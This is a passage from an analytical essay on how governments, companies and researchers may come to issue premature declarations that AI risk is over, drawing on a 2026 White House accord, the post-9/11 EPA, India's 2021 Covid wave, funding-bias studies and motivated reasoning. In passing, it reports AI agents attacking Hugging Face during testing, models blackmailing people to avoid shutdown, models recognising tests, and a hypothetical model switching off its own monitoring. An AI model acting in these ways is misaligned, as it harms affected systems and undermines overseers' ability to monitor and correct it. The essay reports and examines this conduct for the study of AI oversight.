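Nineteen days after Trump dismissed the fear of extinction, he signed the White House Accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company undertook to put four layers of control in place:

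- Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

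The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, they have created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord "a statement of principles" with voluntary commitments, while Trump called it "morally binding".

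Trump expected the companies to comply because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). This risk to the companies probably prevents many ordinary accidents, but by the earlier payoff model it is too weak a deterrent against a catastrophe. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center raised a similar objection, telling Rugaber and colleagues that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

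Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that companies also need this freedom to improve safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the year's hacking incidents.

The accord required little of the government, which held a meeting to address Americans' fears about AI and had a signed document the same day, without passing a law, creating a regulator or delaying a model. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The Hugging Face breach showed that these practices had not always worked.

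Supporters of the accord interpreted it in different ways. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the president's leadership in a post on X and described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu, reporting for Axios, described Sacks as treating the accord as "mission accomplished", which is Axios's phrase rather than his. Sacks's own words fall short of an all-clear, because a company can accept responsibility for a danger that is still growing. Amodei called the accord "a start" and told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

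Each man's reading of the accord supports the policy he wants. Sacks has called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, and Congress has less to do if the companies have taken charge of safety. Amodei wants a law, so he needs the accord to be a first step. The document supports both readings, since it contains specific promises and does not rule out legislation.

On 3 December the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and attached dates to their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet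 to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The dates make the accord easier to check. They also mean the White House could truthfully announce in January that all six companies have auditors, before any auditor has found out whether the controls work. How much such audits could achieve depends on who pays for them and what the auditors are allowed to see.

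At the same meeting the government gave a narrower reassurance. AI companies had recently discovered weaknesses in cryptography, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials have an obvious interest in preventing a panic over online banking, but they limited the claim to one danger and to the near future, and they did not use it as a reason to relax. The day before, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to move to newer standards faster.

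### When the same government restricts AI

The Trump administration has also been stricter with AI companies than its speeches suggest. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models were powerful enough to need special handling. It also told officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

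Participation was voluntary, and Trump stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. According to CGTN, China's state broadcaster, officials first drafted a review period of up to 90 days, and the companies pushed for 14. The final figure of 30 is much closer to what the companies wanted. CGTN also relays reports by Politico and others that Sacks telephoned Trump to argue against the order, saying it would hold back American innovation and help China catch up. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period "the AI industry's latest victory".

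Ten days later the government did use compulsion. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Commerce Department barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everybody the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export-control law unprecedented because it restricted the use of a model as well as the transfer of technology. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

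The ban on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

Lutnick's letter is a small official all-clear, covering one model and a list of users. It may have been correct, since Anthropic could have improved its safeguards or officials could have learned that the existing ones were good enough. But the ban had also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries and taken an American company's best products off the market, and Chatham House thought such unpredictable policy was bad for investors. An official could have written the same letter to end these problems or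 because of new evidence that the model was safe.

Outsiders have also had trouble judging the wider system. Conner (2026) described it in October as licensing in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, and noted that the government had not yet published the framework. If outsiders don't know what requirements a model must meet, a government's approval gives them little information about the model.

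These measures suggest that governments do not always prefer reassurance, and they show which dangers move a government to act. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) observed in June that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, not on broader AI safety. A model that can break into banks and hospitals could embarrass a president within months. Loss of control over a more advanced system seems further away, and working to prevent it now would win him few votes.

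The order also partly reversed Trump's earlier policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results with the government. He objected to it as a burden on innovation and did not claim that a danger had ended, but revoking it removed a precaution, as an all-clear would have. Less than seventeen months later, his government was asking for early access to models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Fortune, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also interprets the June measures as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions.

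### What worried voters want

Public opinion now makes a plain denial risky, because a president who says he has no concern that AI could threaten human survival is disagreeing with most of his voters. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), published by Our World in Data, cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

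It is less clear how many votes politicians lose by dismissing the danger. People can tell a pollster that they are worried about AI and then vote on prices or immigration. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. A politician reading these results would probably conclude that dismissing the danger no longer helps and might lose them a close race.

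Many worried voters want someone to fix the problem and may not want more warnings, so public fear also raises the value of a believable all-clear. A government that once gained by saying there was no danger may later gain more by saying it has dealt with one. Trump's shift between his answer on 10 September and the signing ceremony on 29 September fits this pattern, although the hacking incidents and the developers' own calls for restraint would also explain it.

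Some governments gain more from keeping the public worried about a danger than from declaring it over, for example because emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The incentive depends on the government and the moment. Nobody outside the White House has yet seen the drafts and messages that would show how it arrived at its public statements on AI. Investigators and journalists have found such evidence for two earlier reassurances about other dangers.

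### New York, September 2001

When the World Trade Center collapsed on 11 September 2001, it covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, glass fibres and pulverised concrete. A week later Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was "safe to breathe".

The EPA's Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the agency, published *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* in August 2003. The investigators concluded that when Whitman spoke on 18 September, the agency did not have enough data or analysis for such a sweeping statement. It lacked monitoring results for several pollutants that worried its own experts, including airborne particles and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

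The EPA did have data on asbestos, but they were mixed. Most outdoor air samples were reassuring, but more than a quarter of the settled dust samples contained over 1% asbestos, the agency's benchmark. Regulators had not based that benchmark on health effects, so a sample below 1% was not necessarily safe.

The Inspector General also found that officials at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates environmental policy for the president, had persuaded the EPA to add reassuring statements to its early press releases and delete cautionary ones. The EPA's draft of a release for 16 September, the day before the New York Stock Exchange reopened, reported higher levels of asbestos in some dust samples from the financial district. The published version replaced this with a statement that the outdoor air met workplace standards and was no cause for public concern. The investigators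 found that national security and the desire to reopen Wall Street had influenced what the agency said.

Officials had respectable reasons to want the city working again. The attack was meant to cause fear and economic damage, and an unnecessary evacuation would also have done harm. An editor could remove a warning without believing that the air was poisonous. The editor could think that the early results looked good, that alarming details would confuse people, and that the city needed confidence, and each of these judgments would favor a more reassuring text.

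Whitman's statement was also less wrong than its later reputation suggests. Many rescue workers became ill, but most of them had breathed far heavier dust at the site than people did elsewhere in the city. In a 2002 draft assessment, EPA scientists concluded that people in the surrounding area were unlikely to be harmed by the outdoor air, except from exposure on the day of the attack and possibly the next few days. The Inspector General thought it might take years to determine whether the air had been safe. Dust inside homes and offices was another problem, and a statement about "the air" did nothing to encourage people to have that dust professionally removed.

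The EPA's clearest fault was therefore that it gave a firm answer before it had the measurements to support one. Later evidence was partly favourable, but it could not justify the earlier confidence. An AI all-clear could be premature in the same way, even if no disaster followed.

The EPA case is weak evidence of how often governments do this. It became famous because the reassurance was doubtful and an investigator could compare drafts, while accurate press releases seldom get such attention. The EPA also knew what to measure, and its laboratories could measure it within days. No equivalent test can establish whether a future AI system will be safe, so officials editing a statement about AI would have more room for honest disagreement, and an investigator would find it harder to show that they had gone beyond the data.

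### India, early 2021

In India, scientists also came under this pressure. Reported Covid-19 cases in the country's first wave peaked at nearly 100,000 a day in September 2020 and fell to around 11,000 a day by February 2021. In late January, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the World Economic Forum that India had saved humanity from a disaster by containing the virus effectively. On 7 March, the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, declared that India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic.

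A mathematical model supported the government's position. A committee appointed by its Department of Science and Technology had reported in October 2020 that the epidemic was past its peak and could be largely under control by February if people kept taking precautions. The model implied that many more people had caught the virus than the official count showed, so there were fewer and fewer people left to infect. Committee member Manindra Agrawal told Reuters that about 30% of Indians had probably been infected already, and that the figure could reach 50% by February.

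A direct measurement soon contradicted this. The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's main medical research body, tested blood samples from across the country in December and early January and announced in February that about 21% of people had antibodies. Antibodies fade, so somewhat more people may have been infected. But the survey suggested that well over half the population could still catch the virus, and by early March fewer than 2% of Indians had received a dose of vaccine.

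*As India's Lethal Covid Wave Neared, Politics Overrode Science* (Karan Deep Singh, 2021), a New York Times article, draws on documents and interviews with current and former government researchers. The researchers said that leaders of the medical research council suppressed data that showed the risks, pressed scientists to withdraw a study that cast doubt on the government's efforts, and distanced the council from another study that foresaw a second wave. They linked the pressure to Modi's political goals. Their accounts are strong evidence that some scientists felt pressure, but do not establish that Modi or Vardhan knew the optimistic forecast was wrong.

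Other warnings had emerged by the time Vardhan spoke. Reported cases had been rising for about three weeks. Reuters reported in May 2021 that a group of government scientific advisers had told officials in early March about a new, more contagious variant. Four of the scientists said the government still had not sought major restrictions. Several states were about to hold elections, and Modi and other politicians went on to address large rallies. Millions of pilgrims gathered for a Hindu festival in April.

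By early May India was reporting more than 400,000 cases a day, over twenty times the level on the day of Vardhan's statement. Hospitals ran out of beds and oxygen. *COVID mortality in India* (Jha et al., 2022) used a national telephone survey and government records to estimate that about 2.7 million people died of Covid-19 between April and July 2021, many times the official count for those months.

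Nobody can say how many of the dead would have lived if ministers had been more cautious. The Delta variant caused large waves in many countries whose governments had not declared victory, and India, poor and crowded, could not have stayed locked down indefinitely. The announcement may also have reflected the public mood as much as it shaped it, since many people had already relaxed after months of falling cases. More plausibly, official confidence led India to lose time that it could have used to stock oxygen, vaccinate faster and cancel large gatherings.

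The political damage was modest. Vardhan lost his post in July 2021. Modi's party lost the West Bengal state election in May, but the following year it kept Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state, despite terrible scenes there during the wave. Many things affect elections, and one country's results prove little, but a government watching from abroad would not have learned from this case that a false all-clear ends political careers.

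The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. First, Covid-19 was a familiar kind of danger by 2021. Other countries had already had second waves, and India's daily case counts exposed the mistake within weeks, while the government could still change course. A government that wrongly declared advanced AI safe might have no such counts to watch, and perhaps no time to reverse its decision. Second, an official statement about AI might affect the danger more than Vardhan's did, because a virus spreads whatever a minister says, while people have to build and run an AI system, and governments could stop some of that work if they acted early enough.

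## What do researchers gain from an all-clear?

A minister who wants to declare a danger over usually needs scientists to agree, and in India a committee of modellers did agree. An AI all-clear would also depend on researchers, who have interests of their own. Those who never believed in the danger would look right, and the inventor of a successful safety method would become famous. A developer's safety staff would no longer have to hold up releases their colleagues want.

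### Sceptics and missed forecasts

Every year without a disaster improves the reputation of a sceptic who said the danger was small, whether the danger was never real or is still to come.

In 2023, many leading AI scientists and company heads warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. One writer who shared their concern cautioned that the warnings could backfire. They sounded urgent, but the writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. The writer expected that by 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe, and the warnings would look silly. The risk might be becoming most acute just then, and political leaders who had embarrassed themselves once would be harder to persuade again.

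A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the sceptics, because such a period does little to distinguish a small risk from a large one. But many people would remember a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 as "AI will kill us by 2030", conclude that it had failed, and credit the sceptics.

Some readers of the note doubted that this would happen, because even slow progress would keep producing impressive systems and leave people wondering where it led. Another reader replied that people who benefit from AI every day and see no large-scale harm would accuse the pessimists of crying wolf. So far the evidence favors the doubters, since most American voters are worried about AI three years later. But Mueller's list of failed prophecies is the kind of argument the note anticipated, and it would become more persuasive after a few quiet years.

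### Credit for a method, and pressure at work

An alignment researcher gains most if the danger was real and her own method ended it. Being second to solve a famous problem is worth much less than being first, so she has a reason to announce early. The field has no agreed test for a solution, so she may also have designed the test her method passes.

Rivals partly correct for a researcher's incentive to overstate how well her method works, since they can build their own reputations by breaking it. But they need access to the model, and they can only test systems that exist. A claim that a method will work on systems far more capable than people could therefore earn its inventor credit for years before anyone could refute it. Some researchers, however, have a reason not to say the danger has passed, because their funding depends on its continuing.

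Safety staff at a frontier developer stand to gain less recognition. A favourable assessment pleases colleagues who have spent months on a model, and may raise the value of the assessor's own shares. If an all-clear added 1.5% to the company's value, as in the earlier example, an employee with $4 million in shares would gain $60,000. An unfavourable assessment may cost the company weeks of sales. If the company then fixes the problem, no accident will prove the assessor right. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could point to an accident only because, by their account, the company had not acted.

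Safety staff sometimes prevail, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Those who approve a release may be sincere, because people can come to believe what suits them.

### How funding affects conclusions in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how conclusions vary with funding. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

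This does not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. If 13 of every 100 scientists already doubt that passive smoking is harmful, and the industry hires only those 13, every review it pays for will find no harm even though no author has changed position. The reviews would mislead readers just as much, but the remedy would be different. Scientists should refuse the money if it changes minds, but if the industry picks scientists who already agree with it, someone also has to fund the others.

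Tobacco is an extreme case. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues, covers medicine more broadly. It combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Finding in favour of the sponsor's product | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
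|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report a favourable result. If half of the independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of its maker's studies would. The ratio for harms is the highest, but its confidence interval includes 1, so those four papers do not establish a difference.

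Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83), which a reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed.

Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this with psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. Across many such comparisons, a drug appeared substantially more effective when its own maker paid for the trial. In an example from ScienceBlog, Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three others. This example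 alone could be luck, since a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur about 12% of the time if the 13 wins had fallen at random among the 17 trials.

Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of the effect. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished, explained more. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, or publicly recording a trial before running it, may help. An AI developer can also leave an unwelcome test result unpublished, and outsiders may never learn that it ran the test.

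### Industry money in AI research

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of company-funded and independent safety studies of the same AI model to see whether the company-funded ones reach more reassuring conclusions. Existing studies measure how common industry ties are and which topics they are associated with.

Ties between AI researchers and industry are common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but took no position on whether these conflicts had distorted the findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked only at funding, and found that the industry-funded share of papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022.

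The closest study of AI safety itself is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), who compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. They also searched titles and abstracts for words that indicate risks in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical applications. These topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of it before release.

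A gap of two percentage points is small, and a keyword search will miss some papers. The companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability overall (16%, compared with 12% at the universities). Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday risks on commercial incentives, but also on a tradition of worrying about human extinction, which does not reassure people about AI. They measured which topics researchers chose and did not compare conclusions. Still, their results suggest that an all-clear could be wrong even if no study were biased, because it could accurately summarize the published research and miss a danger that few people had examined.

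The pattern is stronger in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that warranted disclosure, but readers could find a tie in only 20% of the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. Many of these ties were past collaborations rather than payments.

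Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that blames users, but they acknowledge that they cannot show the funding caused this pattern. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of funding and AI use in science, has the same limitation, since researchers who already plan a certain kind of project may seek out private money for it.

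Researchers who refused all industry involvement would lose access to much of the data, because companies hold it. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of industry research but valued the companies' data and skilled researchers. A less drastic step is to label industry research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Readers can use the asterisk to decide which papers to check more closely, but not to identify which ones are wrong.

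### What researchers at the laboratories have said

Several prominent researchers at frontier developers have said that alignment is not solved, which suggests that these incentives are not decisive. If they were, researchers at those companies should be among the first to call alignment solved.

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he had first written for his colleagues. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned". But he worried that developers had so far met only the easy versions of the problem, in which people could still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once models do things too complex for people to understand, developers will lose this way of finding and correcting faults.

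Hubinger also revisited three ways in which he had thought, in early 2024, that training could produce a dangerously misaligned model:

- Pretraining alone could do it. He had put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10%, and lowered it to 1–5% because larger models had not borne out the fear.
- Later training could bring out a bad character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15% in 2024). Developers had seen this happen, but only in models that hid it badly.
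- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward a model for seeking money and power (20–25% in 2024). He still found this the most worrying, and thought developers had barely begun such training.

Hubinger lowered one estimate when evidence came in and named the kind of training that would test another. That makes his argument better than a critic could allow by saying that the hard part of a problem can always be the part nobody has reached yet. A commenter on the essay disagreed that evidence on the hard parts was lacking, arguing that today's AI systems had already shown that intelligence need not look like "ruthless optimization". That is a fair point about the models so far, but it is weaker against Hubinger's third worry, which concerns a kind of training they had hardly undergone.

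His colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, published on 22 January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". In 2025, deceptive behaviour in new models had worried him enough to write an internal memo, which he now admitted "didn't age well". His main evidence for optimism came from automated auditing, in which one AI agent puts a model in a difficult situation and tries to make it misbehave, and another model judges the result. Anthropic's September 2025 model did much better than its May models, and its November model did better still. One kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to almost zero after some simple extra training.

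These audits show that Anthropic could remove faults it knew how to find. A model might also score well because it recognized the test. Leike reported that Anthropic had examined its models' internals and found that such recognition had only a minor effect, though he could not say whether this was true of other companies' models. He agreed with Hubinger that researchers were still working "on easy mode".

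For the harder problem, Leike hopes to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research as well as people do. One reader objected that if a few closely related models do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to notice. Leike needs to answer this objection because the audits he relies on already use AI models to judge other AI models.

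Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, went further in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and he said this method was becoming less dependable as models grew more capable.

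Pachocki's statement is evidence against the simple theory that researchers say whatever would speed up the next release, but not very strong evidence. He was writing seven weeks after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in, when few people would have believed a claim of success. Hubinger's essay is the better counterexample because it came out eight months before the break-in.

Some of the most reassuring statements have come from outside the frontier developers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expected current methods to be enough, since developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause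 human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Garriga-Alonso's claim comes close to being against his own interest, because it made his speciality look unnecessary. That makes it more likely to be sincere, but his argument still depends on the failures being small enough to learn from. Dalrymple's revised figure is not an all-clear, since even 5% would be an enormous risk of extinction.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

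*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes one of the most developed sceptical arguments. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. Like other sceptics, they gain credibility with each year that passes without an AI disaster, but their arguments don't depend on that.

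*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving a risk low priority because it is speculative. The asteroid is also an imperfect comparison, because astronomers could measure it without bringing it any closer, while researchers may not be able to find out whether a far more capable AI system is safe until someone has built it.

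Narayanan and Kapoor are confident mainly because of how organizations adopt technology. They argue that an AI system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage. They regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

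Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence counts against their view. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so an unreliable system can pass its early tests and still reach patients. Caution among customers also could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during testing, before any customer had decided to trust the agents. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI found the fault and paused its work, much as they would expect of a normal industry.

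Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they cannot be certain, and their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* denies that "normal" was meant to trivialize the task of adapting to AI. They want governments to invest in resilience rather than relax, for example by strengthening cybersecurity and screening for biological weapons, which would be useful even if they have underestimated misalignment. They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies. If they are wrong about misalignment, that advice could be very harmful, since more people would have access to systems that nobody could control.

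## How do sincere people come to believe a convenient all-clear?

None of the incentives described so far requires anyone to lie. People often judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. An executive who calls a model safe when he knows it is dangerous is lying, and an employee or an old email may expose him. If he believes what he says, there is no lie to expose, and the law may excuse him too.

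### How a wish affects a judgment

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. What they want to believe affects what they remember and how they weigh it while they build the case.

In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them first. They didn't have to invent anything, since most people have been both shy and outgoing at times. A related experiment found limits to this effect. Extraverts who were told that introversion was an advantage described themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but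 still as much more extraverted than introverts described themselves.

People also apply stricter tests to unwelcome findings. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of paper that supposedly changed colour if their saliva contained an enzyme. It was ordinary paper and never changed. Students who thought that no change meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result than those who thought it meant good news, and more of them repeated the test.

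Kunda calls what such people experience an "illusion of objectivity." They do look at evidence and check it, but they don't notice that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have remembered other things and checked other results.

Suppose a team has to decide by Friday whether a model is safe to release. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the model switches off its own monitoring once. The team remembers earlier alarms that turned out to come from faulty tests. It examines the bad case and finds that the instructions were ambiguous. It rewrites them, runs the test again, sees no misbehaviour, and approves the model. Each step is reasonable, but the team would not have examined or repeated the test if the first run had shown no misbehaviour.

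This difference in treatment can roughly double a model's chance of approval. If the model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will come out clean about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). A team that accepts the first clean result, and repeats a bad one up to twice, will approve the model about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63^3).

Wanting to be accurate helps, but the timing matters. Kunda reviews experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Finding out afterwards made no difference.

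### Taking sides before reading the evidence

If Kunda is right, people who know which conclusion they want before they read the evidence should judge it differently from people who find out later. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by having pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. The students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, both paid legal costs and the driver paid what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. Before negotiating, each student predicted the judge's award, with a small bonus for coming within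 $5,000 of it.

Some students learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. In the first group, students playing motorcyclists predicted awards about $18,600 higher on average than those playing drivers did. In the second group the gap was about $6,900, which can only have been chance, because nobody had a role yet. Settlement rates reported by the legal scholar Richard McAdams (1998) imply that 28% of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

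The difference between the two groups came from having a side while reading. Wanting to win cannot explain it by itself, because both groups had the same roles and the same money at stake by the time they negotiated. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

The size of the effect is less certain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

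In a larger study, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to argue one side of an insider-trading case or to act as judge. Most had 40 minutes or less with the case. Over half of those who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. Reminding some students that they should now answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

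*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) compared people's public judgments with the private ones they gave when they had clear incentives to be objective. The two were consistent, which suggests that the participants in these experiments believed their own biased assessments.

The bias shrank sharply when people listed the weaknesses of their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to do this before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest, and the gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 instead of $21,783. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

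Employees of an AI developer know which side they are on long before they see the test results. By then, they have usually accepted the job, received shares and heard the launch date. These experiments suggest that reminding them to be objective would help little, and that asking each of them to write down the best reasons to think the model is unsafe might help more. Experience may not protect them either. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people with extensive experience of their role were too optimistic about the result.

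AI staff also differ from the students in ways that could strengthen or weaken the bias. They have far more money at stake and years to get used to their side, but they know the subject well and could suffer badly if they are wrong.

### How NASA got used to a warning

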